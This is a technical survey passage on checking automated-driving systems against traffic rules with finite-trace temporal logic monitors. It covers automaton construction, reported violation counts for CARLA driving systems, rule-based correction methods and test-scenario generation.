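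MONA builds small automata for the parts of the first-order formula and combines them. For "and", it runs two automata side by side. For "not", it swaps accepting and non-accepting states. For "there is a position", it removes that position from the input. This makes the automaton nondeterministic, so MONA must make it deterministic again.

The transitions also need a compact form, because a table with a column for each of the 16,384 combinations of SGSM's 14 propositions would mostly repeat the same entries. MONA and Spot instead use decision diagrams, which test one proposition at a time and skip those that don't affect the next state. In the "owed" state of the pedestrian rule, for example, the diagram tests only *stopped*.

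Long formulas are often manageable if the translator splits them into parts, translates each part separately and combines the resulting automata. *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) credits this method for the success of two tools, Lisa and Lydia, on large formulas. Spot offers it as an option and can shrink each automaton before combining them. Some formulas still take too long to translate. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which used Spot on 1,145 problems from a competition for synthesis tools, building the automata exceeded the 300-second limit on 30 of them.

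Formulas that refer only to the past avoid the second exponential. The stop-sign rule, for example, can say that whenever the car is past the line, it has stopped at some point up to now:

$$\mathbf{H}\,(\textit{pastLine} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\textit{stopped})$$

H means "at every sample so far" and O means "at this sample or an earlier one". *O stopped* is true now if the car is stopped now or if *O stopped* was true one sample ago. A monitor can update every part of a past formula in this way, from the current sample and the previous values. It needs one bit for each part, so the automaton for a formula with *k* parts needs at most about $2^k$ states. In *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues derive the improvement from a general result about reading sequences backwards.

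Rewriting a future formula with past operators does not always help. The automaton for the formula above that compares the last sample with earlier ones needs $2^{2^n}$ states however the formula is written, so any version with past operators must have about $2^n$ parts. The rules that benefit are those that are short when written with past operators. LTLf2DFA accepts formulas with either past or future operators, but not both in the same formula.

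For the driving rules in SGSM, none of this is a practical obstacle. The seven rules without a time limit have between two and four states each. G ¬*isOppLane* needs one state for "no violation yet" and one for "violated". The rule about releasing the throttle needs a third, because the automaton must keep track of whether the previous sample showed a gap of 4 to 7 metres. The stop-sign rule needs four:

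- No duty to stop is outstanding, and a sign controls the lane or the recording has just begun.
- No sign controlled the lane in the latest sample, so one that appears next will create a duty to stop.
- A sign controls the lane and the car has not yet stopped.
- The car has passed the sign without stopping.

### The first-come rule, sample by sample

The waiting part of the first-come rule has the form *wait U gone*. Here *wait* means that the second car is at the junction but not fully inside it, and *gone* means that the first car is no longer at the junction. Unfolding the until operator by one sample gives

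$$\textit{wait}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{gone} \;\equiv\; \textit{gone} \vee \big(\textit{wait} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,(\textit{wait}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{gone})\big)$$

If the first car has gone, nothing remains to check. If it is still there and the second car is waiting, the same formula applies to the next sample. Otherwise no later event can repair the violation. The automaton therefore has three states:

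| State | Next, if *gone* | Next, if *wait* but not *gone* | Next, if neither | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending (start) | satisfied | pending | violated | no |
| Satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | yes |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | no |

"Satisfied" and "violated" are trap states, which the automaton can never leave. The automaton for the complete formula needs two more states, for the two samples in which the precondition establishes who arrived first.

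Suppose the first car is at the junction at sample 0 and the second arrives at sample 1. The second car must then wait from sample 2 onwards. The table shows the state after each sample for three ways the encounter could continue.

| Recording | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | LTLf | SceneFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first car has left by sample 4 | pending | pending | satisfied | true | no violation |
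| The second car enters at sample 3, with the first still there | pending | violated | violated | false | violation |
| The recording stops after sample 3, with both waiting | pending | pending | | false | no violation |

The table shows the copy of the automaton that SceneFlow starts at sample 0. Copies that start later, with the same two cars in the same roles, move immediately to "satisfied", because the second car is already at the junction and the precondition no longer holds.

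### When the automaton is still pending

Standard LTLf and SceneFlow differ only on the recording that was cut short. That recording ends in the "pending" state, which is not accepting, so standard LTLf rejects it. SceneFlow counts only rejecting trap states as violations and discards the pending copy. A longer recording therefore cannot overturn any violation SceneFlow reports.

The automaton for the pedestrian rule has no rejecting trap state, so SceneFlow can never report a breach of an open-ended duty like this one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* by assuming that every rule either forbids something or requires it within a given number of steps. With a deadline, failing to act also leads to a rejecting trap state.

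Counting only rejecting trap states can also hide a failure to yield. *fullyIn* is false while a car is partly inside the junction. If the second car pulls out and hits the first car halfway in, and the tester ends the run at the first collision, the automaton is still pending. SceneFlow then reports no yielding violation, even though a failure to yield caused the crash. A separate rule against collisions would catch the crash but would not identify which car should have waited.

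Testers can keep SceneFlow's protection for waiting drivers without losing such cases if they save the last state of each copy instead of discarding it. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a "coloured" automaton that makes this easy. Before the test, a program checks which states can still reach an accepting state and which can still reach a non-accepting one. It then labels each state as temporarily or permanently true or false. In the first-come rule, the "pending" state is temporarily false. In SGSM's stop-sign rule, the state for a car that has not yet stopped is temporarily true, because the formula allows the recording to end while the car is still approaching. A tester could list the temporarily false copies separately and examine or extend those runs.

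### What one step means in seconds

A DFA measures time by counting samples, so its meaning depends on the sampling rate. For example, the automaton for SGSM's limit on time spent in a junction counts successive samples in the junction and reports a violation when the count reaches *N*. It needs *N* + 1 states, one for each count from 0 to *N* − 1 and one for "violated".

| Limit | *N* at 2 Hz | States | *N* at 20 Hz | States |
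|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | 21 | 200 | 201 |
| 15 seconds | 30 | 31 | 300 | 301 |

An engineer who changes the sampling rate must rebuild these automata. If *N* stayed at 10 when the rate rose from 2 to 20 Hz, the limit would shrink from five seconds to half a second. The timing is also approximate, because at 2 Hz a stay of five seconds in the junction always produces at least ten samples, but a stay of 4.6 seconds can too, depending on when the samples are taken. The monitor can report a violation up to half a second early at 2 Hz and up to a twentieth of a second early at 20 Hz. Signal temporal logic states such limits directly in seconds.

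The yielding rule codes "approximately the same time" as one step, so the length of time this allows depends on the sampling rate. *Scene Flow Specifications* uses 20 Hz for scenarios supplied with CARLA and 2 Hz for tests of three driving systems, which makes the limit 0.05 seconds in the first experiment and 0.5 seconds in the second. The paper argues that discrete time adds no new imprecision, because sensors already deliver data in discrete frames. That is true of an existing recording, but a tester with a simulator chooses the sampling rate.

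At 2 Hz, chance also affects which rule the monitor applies. If two cars arrive 0.3 seconds apart, there is a 40 per cent probability that no sample falls between the arrivals, and the monitor then applies the rule for simultaneous arrivals. Otherwise it applies the first-come rule. The same drive can therefore produce different verdicts depending on when the recorder started.

Li and colleagues instead determine the order of arrival from how long each vehicle has been standing still, which is part of its record. The vehicle that has waited longer goes first. If the simulator was already measuring waiting times when the recording began, their rule can order two cars that were at the junction from the start, which SceneFlow's formula cannot. But their rule for ties requires exactly equal waiting times, and the simulator updates these once per step, so what counts as a tie still depends on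 the length of a step.

### Many copies of a small automaton

A five-state automaton takes almost no time to run, but SceneFlow needs a lot of computation because it runs a separate copy for every way of assigning vehicles, lanes and junctions to a rule's entities, and starts new copies at every sample. For one rule with three entities, *Scene Flow Specifications* estimates that an unoptimised monitor would need about $10^{28000}$ automata to check the study's 33 recordings. The actual implementation used about $10^8$.

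The larger figure overstates the saving because it comes from multiplying together the numbers of assignments at every sample. A copy keeps its assignments once it has them, so these numbers should be added instead. In the paper's example, with three assignments at each of two samples, the monitor starts six copies rather than nine. The recordings contain 44,455 samples in total and at most 813 entities each, so addition gives an upper limit of about $2 \times 10^{13}$ copies. The optimisations are still essential, since they reduce this number by a factor of about 200,000.

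Typing the entities accounts for part of the reduction in possible assignments. The first-come rule has two vehicle roles and one junction role, and each may stay undefined. In a scene with 12 vehicles, three junctions and 85 other nodes, there are 101 × 101 × 101, or about a million, possible assignments if any node can fill any role. If only vehicles can fill the vehicle roles and only junctions can fill the junction role, 13 × 13 × 4 = 676 remain.

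Lazy binding delays each assignment until it can affect the result. The lane-keeping rule, for example, involves a vehicle, the lane from which it enters a junction and the lane into which it leaves. With 12 vehicles and 80 lanes, assigning all three at once gives 76,800 combinations. The first sample depends only on the vehicle and the entry lane, so there are only 960 combinations to check. At most 12 remain after that sample, because a vehicle can be wholly in only one lane. The monitor tries exit lanes only for vehicles that then enter the junction. Copies with the same assignments share the results of graph queries, so the monitor does not repeat those queries.

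The researchers tested whether this was fast enough to process samples from a car at 2 Hz, which allows 0.5 seconds for each. They used a server processor to check 12 versions of the eight rules, looking only for violations by the ego vehicle.

| | All rules in sequence | All rules in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent of samples took at most | 0.45 s | 0.21 s |
| Samples that took more than 0.5 s | 4.12% | 0.37% |
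| Longest time for one sample | 18.31 s | 13.46 s |

The paper concludes that the monitor is suitable for real-time use. The figures only partly support this, because they exclude the time needed to build the scene graph, which averaged 0.288 seconds in the earlier SGSM experiments. On similar hardware, that would leave about 0.21 seconds for the rules, just enough for 95 per cent of samples in parallel but too little for many samples in sequence. At 20 Hz the monitor would have only 0.05 seconds. Checking time also rises with the number of entities, so the monitor is most likely to fall behind at busy junctions, where yielding matters most. The researchers suggest checking the vehicles nearest the junction first, so that the monitor misses fewer violations if it runs out of time.

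### During the run or afterwards

These time limits apply only to online checking on a moving car. A tester who checks a saved recording can wait 13 seconds for a difficult sample. Online checking in a simulator can also run without a deadline, because in CARLA's synchronous mode the client can finish evaluating the rules before it requests the next update.

Online checking lets a tester end a run as soon as an automaton reaches "violated", which saves simulation time. On a real car, reaching this state could trigger a correction, such as steering back out of the opposing lane. A minimal DFA detects a violation at the earliest possible sample because it merges all states from which acceptance is impossible into a single trap state. Offline checking has the whole trace available, so the tester can correct a faulty formula and re-evaluate it without repeating the drive, provided the recording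 contains the necessary data.

Both methods find the same violations if the monitor counts only rejecting trap states. Under standard LTLf, an online monitor cannot give a verdict on a pending copy until the run is declared over.

### Simplifying a rule before checking it

Many evaluations are unnecessary because the scene already determines their result. RvADS, the framework that Li and colleagues built around the LGSVL driving simulator, removes some of these before it constructs an automaton. It first replaces each statement about "every vehicle" or "every entrance" with a list of statements about the individual vehicles or entrances in the scene. It then evaluates everything that depends only on fixed objects, such as the positions of signs and the layout of the junction, and leaves the rest to the automaton.

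The framework's rule that the vehicle on the right goes first refers to two entrances and two vehicles. At a junction with four entrances and four vehicles, it expands into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 statements. The first entrance is to the right of the second in only four of the 16 ordered pairs of entrances. For the other 12 pairs, the precondition is false whatever the vehicles do, so 192 statements can be dropped and 64 remain.

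Knowledge about moving vehicles can also simplify a rule's formula. In *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff (2025) calculate every position and speed the ego vehicle could reach at each future step. If even the closest possible position is a safe distance behind another car, they replace the safe-distance rule for that car with "true" at that step. They also use relations between vehicles. If one car drives behind another and both are ahead of the ego vehicle, a safe distance to the nearer car can guarantee a safe distance to the farther one. They prove that the simplified formula gives the same verdict as the original for every motion the ego vehicle could make in that scene.

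They tested the method on scenes from recorded traffic, with a planner that proposed many possible paths for the ego vehicle:

| | Motorway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 200 | 10 |
| Paths checked per scene | 100 | 20 |
| Average speed-up | 5.8 times | 8.3 times |
| Longest time, original rules | 24 s | 3.3 s |
| Longest time, simplified rules | 4.3 s | 0.59 s |
| Share of time spent on simplifying | 12% | 16% |

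The simplified rules gave the same verdicts as the original rules in every case. However, a planner can simplify the rules once and check many paths, while a test evaluator often has only one recording per scene. Assuming that checking time grows in proportion to the number of paths, simplifying the motorway rules took about as long as checking two paths against the original rules, so it would slow down the check of a single recording. Simplifying the intersection rules took less than half the time of one such check, so it would still save time. Map facts are more likely to save testers time, because they can be reused for every run on the same map.

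At the intersection, which had no priority signs, the program reduced both the stop-sign rule and the priority-sign rule to "true" in all ten scenes. A tester who sees this knows that neither rule can be violated in the scene, and can change the scene before running the simulation.

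## What rule checks have found in tested driving systems

The SGSM researchers applied their nine rules to Interfuser, LAV and TCP, the three systems that ranked highest in June 2022 on the Autonomous Driving Leaderboard, CARLA's public driving competition. Interfuser and LAV each use several cameras and a laser scanner, while TCP uses a single camera. Each system drove ten routes through a simulated town with traffic lights, stop signs, cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers tested three of the rules with three thresholds each, which made 15 monitors in total, and checked two samples per second. Toledo reports 188 violations out of a possible 450 (3 systems × 10 routes × 15 monitors), since each monitor recorded only the first violation on a route.

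The table gives the number of routes with a violation. Where a rule has three time limits, the three numbers are for 5, 10 and 15 seconds.

| Rule | Interfuser | TCP | LAV | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In the rightmost lane, do not steer right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Do not drive fast within 4 m of a vehicle (three speeds) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
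| Release the throttle when the gap shrinks below 4 m | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Do not straddle lanes beyond the limit | 10, 5, 5 | 5, 3, 3 | 8, 6, 5 | 23, 14, 13 |
| Leave a junction within the limit | 10, 5, 5 | 8, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 1 | 28, 11, 6 |
| Stop at a stop sign | 7 | 8 | 7 | 22 |

The total of 188 depends heavily on how the researchers set up the count. The two rules with time limits account for 95 violations, and a car that spends 20 seconds in a junction adds three. Another 30 come from the steering rule, which a car breaks by following a right-hand bend. Counting each rule once gives 112 violations out of 270 with the most lenient time limits and 144 with the strictest.

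The ranking of the systems also changes when the two timed rules are left out. With those rules included, TCP has the lowest total, 51, against 65 for LAV and 72 for Interfuser. Without them, LAV has the lowest total, 29, against 32 each for TCP and Interfuser.

### Slow junctions and unexplained stops

TCP had eight violations of the junction rule with a 5-second limit and none with a 10-second limit, so they show only that the shorter limit left no margin for a left turn across a wide road. Interfuser still broke the rule on five routes with a 15-second limit. That result holds for any reasonable limit, although it is unclear from the count whether the car was stuck, creeping or waiting for someone.

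The researchers examined all 17 reported violations of the rule against stopping without a reason. Nine stops had no justification, and the other eight were false alarms. In four of the false alarms, the car had stopped behind a stationary vehicle more than 7 metres ahead, too far away for the formula to count it as a reason. In the other four, a traffic light was just changing from red. The formula allows no reaction time, so a car braking for a red light breaks the rule if the light changes shortly before the car stops.

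The researchers published no such breakdown for the stop-sign rule, which the systems broke on 22 of 30 routes. The known gaps in that formula mostly cause it to miss violations, which would make 22 too low. CARLA's own scoring, which does not use the formula, only partly supports the SGSM results. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues used CARLA's scoring in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* to evaluate fine-tuned versions of TCP and Interfuser on ten routes in the same town. TCP averaged 1.1 stop-sign infractions per drive, which agrees with SGSM. Interfuser committed none, although SGSM had reported violations on seven of its ten routes.

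Fine-tuning may account for some of the difference. Another possible cause is the proposition *hasStop*, which covers stop lines as well as stop signs. If the graph includes the stop lines at traffic lights, a car that lawfully drives through on green violates the formula. Checking this would require replaying Interfuser's seven routes.

### Failures to yield

*Scene Flow Specifications* repeated the experiment with the same three systems and rules that follow particular vehicles. The main finding concerned the first-come rule.

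| | Ego vehicle failed to yield | Other vehicles failed to yield | Ego vehicle left the junction in the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 16 | 28 | 2 |
| LAV | 14 | 23 | 7 |
| Interfuser | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Total in 30 runs | 34 | 69 | 9 |

These numbers are not comparable with SGSM's because the monitor keeps counting after the first violation and evaluates each pair of vehicles separately. A car that enters ahead of two earlier arrivals can therefore add two violations. *Scene Flow Specifications* also does not report how many times the ego vehicle yielded when it had to, so the 34 failures could be most of the encounters or a small fraction.

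The simulator controls the other vehicles, which failed 69 times. If they do not take turns by order of arrival, a system that learned to drive among them is unlikely to have learned to do so either. Some of the 69 failures may also be false alarms, because the formula makes drivers wait even for oncoming vehicles whose paths they would not cross. A rule that so many drivers break should be re-examined, by the test that Esterle and colleagues applied to human traffic.

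Interfuser's low count is consistent with CARLA's finding that it obeys stop signs. The researchers note that the three systems were not designed to meet these rules and that the leaderboard did not score compliance with them. The counts are for research software from around 2022.

### Ten violations in recordings of correct driving

The same researchers also checked three recorded drives that CARLA supplies as examples of particular traffic situations. They expected no violations, but their monitor reported ten.

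In the first recording, of a busy T-junction, the monitor reported three failures to yield by vehicles that had stopped several metres short of the stop line. The graph did not yet place these vehicles at the junction, so they were missing from the order of arrival. If another car pulled up later but closer to the line, it would count as the earlier arrival, and the vehicle that had arrived first would be reported for failing to yield when it went.

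In the second recording, the ego vehicle reaches a junction before an ambulance, which then runs its stop sign. The ego vehicle correctly gives way. The monitor reported a violation by the ambulance because the first-come formula has no exception for emergency vehicles. Adding a precondition that the second vehicle has no emergency lights on would remove this violation. The report could still be useful inside a moving car, because a system that has not recognised the ambulance would at least detect that another vehicle is taking the ego vehicle's turn, and could stop.

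In the third, the ego vehicle crosses into the opposing lane to pass two bicycles and is still there when an oncoming vehicle appears. This may be a real fault, or the scenario's designers may have considered a smaller gap acceptable.

The remaining five violations come from thresholds that the researchers deliberately made strict because no vehicle broke the realistic versions. Three are for following another vehicle too closely for half a second. Two are for passing a bicycle with less than 7 metres between centres, where the realistic version required 2 metres.

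Together with the 17 stops, this makes 27 violations whose circumstances the studies describe:

| What happened | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the road for no reason | 9 | Bad driving |
| Oncoming vehicle appeared during overtaking | 1 | Bad driving, or a strict threshold |
| Stopped behind a vehicle more than 7 m ahead | 4 | Threshold |
| Followed too closely for half a second | 3 | Threshold |
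| Passed a bicycle with less than 7 m between centres | 2 | Threshold |
| Stopped as a light changed from red | 4 | Formula misses the law's intent |
| Stopped short of the line and lost its turn | 3 | Formula misses the law's intent |
| Ambulance took priority | 1 | Formula misses the law's intent |

At most ten of the 27 cases show bad driving. The 27 are not a random sample, since half of the recorded cases come from deliberately strict thresholds, and the share of bad driving among the 34 failures to yield could be much higher. But these are the cases that somebody looked at, and they justify replaying a violation before concluding that the car drove badly.

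The explanations require different repairs. A tester can usually find a threshold error by varying the number, as with TCP's slow junctions. In the ambulance case, the formula lacked a condition, which a tester can find only by comparing the recording with the law.

### Newer systems

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a field test at a national competition in China, where 20 systems from leading research institutions drove real cars on real roads among computer-generated traffic. A monitor in the boot of each car compared the movements of all vehicles with rules derived from traffic law. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians on marked crossings.

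Experts confirmed every violation this monitor reported, whereas the CARLA counts had no such check. The organisers chose complex urban scenes, so the result does not show how often the systems fail in ordinary traffic, but it suggests that yielding remained a weak point in research systems well after 2022.

Other recent studies search for violations instead of sampling ordinary drives. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a program that generates test scenes for several automated cars at once. On Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, it found cars that sped, ran red lights and ignored stop signs, and found more of them than DoppelTest, an earlier generator. *ROMAN* (2026) describes a generator that produced a single scene with 18 violations of Chinese traffic law, compared with at most 16 and 9 for two earlier tools.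 These results show that the faults exist and that the search works, but not how often a car would break the rules in ordinary driving, because the generators look for the worst case.

### Rules inside a planner

Esterle and colleagues used LTLf monitors in a simulated lane merge both to plan the ego vehicle's path and to evaluate it afterwards. They took the vehicles' starting positions from recordings of real traffic, and software drove every vehicle. The ego vehicle had a target speed of 14 metres per second and the others had a target speed of 10, so it had to interact with them.

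Planners that considered only collisions and comfort broke the zipper rule in about a quarter of the scenes, although they hardly ever crashed. The same researchers had measured a violation rate of roughly 1 to 2 per cent among human drivers. Adding a safe-distance rule reduced zipper violations slightly, because the larger gap sometimes left room for a merging car. When the planner included both the zipper and safe-distance rules, zipper violations disappeared, whichever rule had priority. A few safe-distance violations remained because the ego vehicle had started too close to the car ahead, and a tester should discard these.

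The study shows that avoiding crashes is not enough to ensure lawful merging. Its perfect score is less informative, because the planner had an exact model of how the other vehicles would react. The same monitor was also used both to set the planner's target and to score the result, so a mistake in the zipper formula would have gone unnoticed.

### A monitor for traffic lights

Monitors can also intervene during a drive. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built one from three LTL formulas for a car that approaches a light as it changes to amber. The formulas compare the car's distance *d* from the stop line with two others. $X_C$ is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and $X_0$ is the greatest distance from which it can still cross before the light turns red. With shortened names,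 the formula for the awkward case between them is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{wasGreen} \wedge \textit{amber} \wedge X_0 < d < X_C) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\textit{emergencyBraking}\big)$$

In 100 simulated runs at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke the traffic-light rules, and the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. The runs provide little evidence about automated driving, because the researchers emulated the driving system with manual control. The test scenes also had the car approach a red light on a straight road, so they hardly tested the case of emergency braking at amber.

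That formula is stricter than the law it came from. Under the Vienna Convention, a driver may pass an amber light if the vehicle cannot stop safely, and the researchers define a car closer than $X_C$ as unable to do so. A driver who lawfully continued would break the formula. Another of the three formulas requires gentle braking when *d* equals $X_C$ exactly, but a car at 13 metres per second moves 65 centimetres between samples at 20 Hz and would usually skip that value. The program tests a range of distances instead, so it does not implement the formula as written.

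Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor, tested with simulated camera and laser data, recognised the relevant traffic light in every test up to 76 metres away. Within 25 metres, it also treated lights for other lanes as relevant, one or two of them at first and three or four below 10 metres. At a real junction, it could therefore brake for a red light that applies only to another lane.

### Using violations to train or correct a car

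A violation found in testing can also be used to train the driving model. Toledo and his colleagues did this with T4PC ("training for property conformance"). For every image in the training data, a program uses a scene graph to check whether a rule's precondition holds. If it holds but the model's steering or acceleration breaks the postcondition, the training procedure adds a penalty.

Fine-tuning TCP with two rules about stop signs reduced its stop-sign infractions by 38 per cent compared with fine-tuning on the same data without the rules, averaged over three lengths of training with 250 test drives for each. For Interfuser, the longest training reduced red-light infractions from 0.42 to 0.19 per drive, but the car ran out of time on more routes. These figures come from CARLA's own scoring, so the improvement was measured independently of the rules used in training.

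A later method, M4PC ("monitoring for property compliance"), leaves the driving system unchanged and corrects its commands during the drive. It finds all rules whose preconditions hold, works out which commands satisfy all of them, and replaces the system's command with the nearest permitted one. Toledo and colleagues tested it on TCP, Interfuser and Pylot, a system made of separate modules that T4PC cannot train. One version read the scene graph from the simulator, and the other built it from camera images. Each figure is an average over 50 drives:

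| Events per drive | Without rules | T4PC | M4PC, simulator data | M4PC, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP: stop-sign infractions | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TCP: collisions with vehicles | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| TCP: blocked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interfuser: red-light infractions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Interfuser: blocked | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Pylot: stop-sign infractions | 0.44 | – | 0.00 | 0.24 |
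| Pylot: red-light infractions | 0.54 | – | 0.38 | 0.52 |

With simulator data, correction removed most of the targeted infractions. With cameras, it still helped at stop signs but had almost no effect at red lights, probably because the perception software missed distant signals. Collisions rose for TCP, though only from 5 to 11 in 50 drives. TCP's overall driving score rose from 77 to 87 with simulator data. The paper calls this improvement significant, but its p-value of 0.0504 is just above the usual limit of 0.05.

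Neither method uses temporal formulas. Each rule depends only on the current moment, which causes a problem at stop signs. One rule makes a moving car brake if it is within 10 metres of a stop sign. The other makes a stationary car there accelerate if the road ahead is clear. When the car starts moving again, it is still near the sign, so the first rule makes it brake again. An LTLf formula avoids this because its automaton records that the car has already stopped. The lack of memory may be one reason TCP got blocked more often under both methods. Toledo and colleagues list corrections over a sequence of actions as future work.

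### Checks on real camera images

Almost all of these results rest on exact positions from a simulator. The main LTLf test on real images covers 199 short drives from Waymo's public dataset, recorded in San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix. Toledo had a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, report how far away vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians were. A monitor then checked three rules of the form

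$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{near} \wedge \textit{fast} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\textit{near} \wedge \textit{fast})) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\textit{braking}\big)$$

He compared the verdicts with those that the same formulas gave on the dataset's own annotations.

| Brake if something is | and the speed is at least | Violations found | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within 25 m | 25 mph | 14 | 5 | 2 |
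| 25 to 40 m away | 35 mph | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 to 60 m away | 45 mph | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor found 27 of 34 violations and raised four false alarms, so 13 per cent of the 31 violations it reported were false. The dissertation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, but this is a share of all drives. In most drives the car was too slow for the rule to apply, so no perception error could have caused a false alarm.

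Some errors occurred when an object was close to the boundary between two distance bands. In one drive, the model assigned a car about 40 metres away to the 40 to 60 metre band, so the monitor missed a violation of the rule for the 25 to 40 metre band.

The task would be harder on the road, because in the test the model received the outline of every object from the annotations. On a wider set of driving images, its accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 without those outlines. It also took more than five seconds per image. The underlying model, LLaVA 1.5, is several generations old, and a current one would probably be more accurate.

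A violation of these rules is also weak evidence of bad driving. The rules apply to anything nearby in the camera's view, so a car that passes a parked vehicle at 30 miles per hour without braking breaks the first rule. None of them refers to lanes, signs or traffic lights. A monitor would have to recognise these before it could check the stop-sign or first-come rule on a real road.

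## Generating tests in which a rule applies

In most of those 199 drives the car was too slow for the braking rules to apply, so it could not have broken them. Logicians call such a pass vacuous, because the formula G(*A* → *B*) is true of every recording in which *A* never happens. A test report that lists only violations will therefore show zero both for a rule the car obeyed fifty times and for a rule that never applied.

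Engineers who verify computer hardware ran into the problem early. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote one group who found that about a fifth of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or its environment.

A program can detect a vacuous pass by making the formula harder to satisfy and checking the recording against it again. In the pedestrian rule, G(*waiting* → F *stopped*), it can replace F *stopped* with "false". This gives G ¬*waiting*, which a recording satisfies only if it contains no waiting pedestrian. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a vacuous recording in this way and states that treating such a recording as a useful test is pointless.

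Ball and Kupferman's general method tries such a replacement for every part of the formula, but they define this check for infinite runs. Replacing *waiting* with "true" gives G F *stopped*, which requires the car to be stopped infinitely often on an infinite run, but only in the last state on a finite trace. If the recording ends while the car is stopped for a waiting pedestrian, the method would flag a good test as vacuous. For traffic rules it is safer to check only the precondition.

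A monitor can also collect this information as it runs, by logging which transitions of the automaton it takes. In the pedestrian automaton, the transition from "clear" to "owed" occurs only when someone is waiting and the car has not yet stopped. If no recording in a test suite triggers that transition, the rule never required the car to do anything in those tests.

Results for one rule sometimes show that another rule applied. The three driving systems in Toledo's tests never broke the rule against driving fast within 4 metres of another vehicle. On eight routes, however, they broke the rule about releasing the throttle, which is possible only once the gap has shrunk below 4 metres. The first rule therefore applied on at least those routes.

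A pass may be vacuous because the tests did not produce the situation the rule covers, or because the system cannot get into that situation. Ball and Kupferman call the second problem strong vacuity. More tests will not solve it, so somebody has to re-examine the system or the rule.

### Splitting the precondition

STADA, the test generator by Saha and colleagues, takes a rule's precondition and a limit on the number of objects of each type, and builds scenes in which the precondition should come true. It first rewrites every "if … then" using "not", "and" and "or", then splits each "*A* or *B*" into three mutually exclusive cases: *A* without *B*, *B* without *A*, and both.

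The following precondition, adapted from an example in the paper, is meant to describe a car that overtakes the ego vehicle. Another car is to the left of the ego vehicle or behind it, and later a car is ahead:

$$(\textit{carLeft} \vee \textit{carBehind}) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{carAhead}$$

Splitting gives three formulas whose only operators are "and", "not" and F. STADA turns each formula into relational graphs, which resemble scene graphs but also have a time label on every edge, such as "at the start", "next" or "eventually". The program adds cars up to the limit and tries every way of attaching the required relations to them. It discards contradictory graphs, such as one with a car both ahead of and behind another. If two graphs differ only in the names of the cars, it keeps one.

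Assuming that a car cannot be to the left and behind at the same time, the example produces these numbers of graphs:

| Formula | One other car | Up to two other cars |
|---|---|---|
| *carLeft* ∧ ¬*carBehind* ∧ F *carAhead* | 1 | 5 |
| ¬*carLeft* ∧ *carBehind* ∧ F *carAhead* | 1 | 5 |
| *carLeft* ∧ *carBehind* ∧ F *carAhead* | 0 | 3 |

With two cars, the last row has one car on the left and one behind, and either or both end up ahead. The precondition is loose because it doesn't require the car ahead to be the one that was on the left or behind. In one of the 13 graphs, a car stays on the left while the ego vehicle catches up with a different car, so no car overtakes another.

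The number of combinations grows quickly. For two relations and a limit of five cars, the program has to try 1,024 before it discards any. The method also assumes that the precondition contains no G. This is usually true, because a precondition typically describes something that is false at first and then becomes true.

### Placing and pacing the vehicles

For each graph, STADA writes a program in Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing traffic scenes. The program sets hard constraints on the scene with *require* statements, and the rest is sampled at random. If the graph places a car "near" the ego vehicle at the start, the program requires a distance of more than 10 and at most 16 metres, as "near" is defined in the scene graphs. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), who include some of Scenic's developers, generated simulated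 tests from formal scenario descriptions and selected some to run on a test track.

Every vehicle then needs a route. STADA looks for end points that fit the later relations in the graph, such as a point in front of the ego vehicle for a car that must end up there, and widens the search if it finds none. It computes the *k* shortest routes to the end point and chooses among them one at a time. Each new choice is the candidate $r$ with the greatest average distance from the set $S$ of routes already chosen:

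$$\bar{d}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} d(r,s)$$

Here $d(r,s)$ is the average distance between the points of routes $r$ and $s$. The aim is to include lane changes and changes of position rather than several near-copies of one route.

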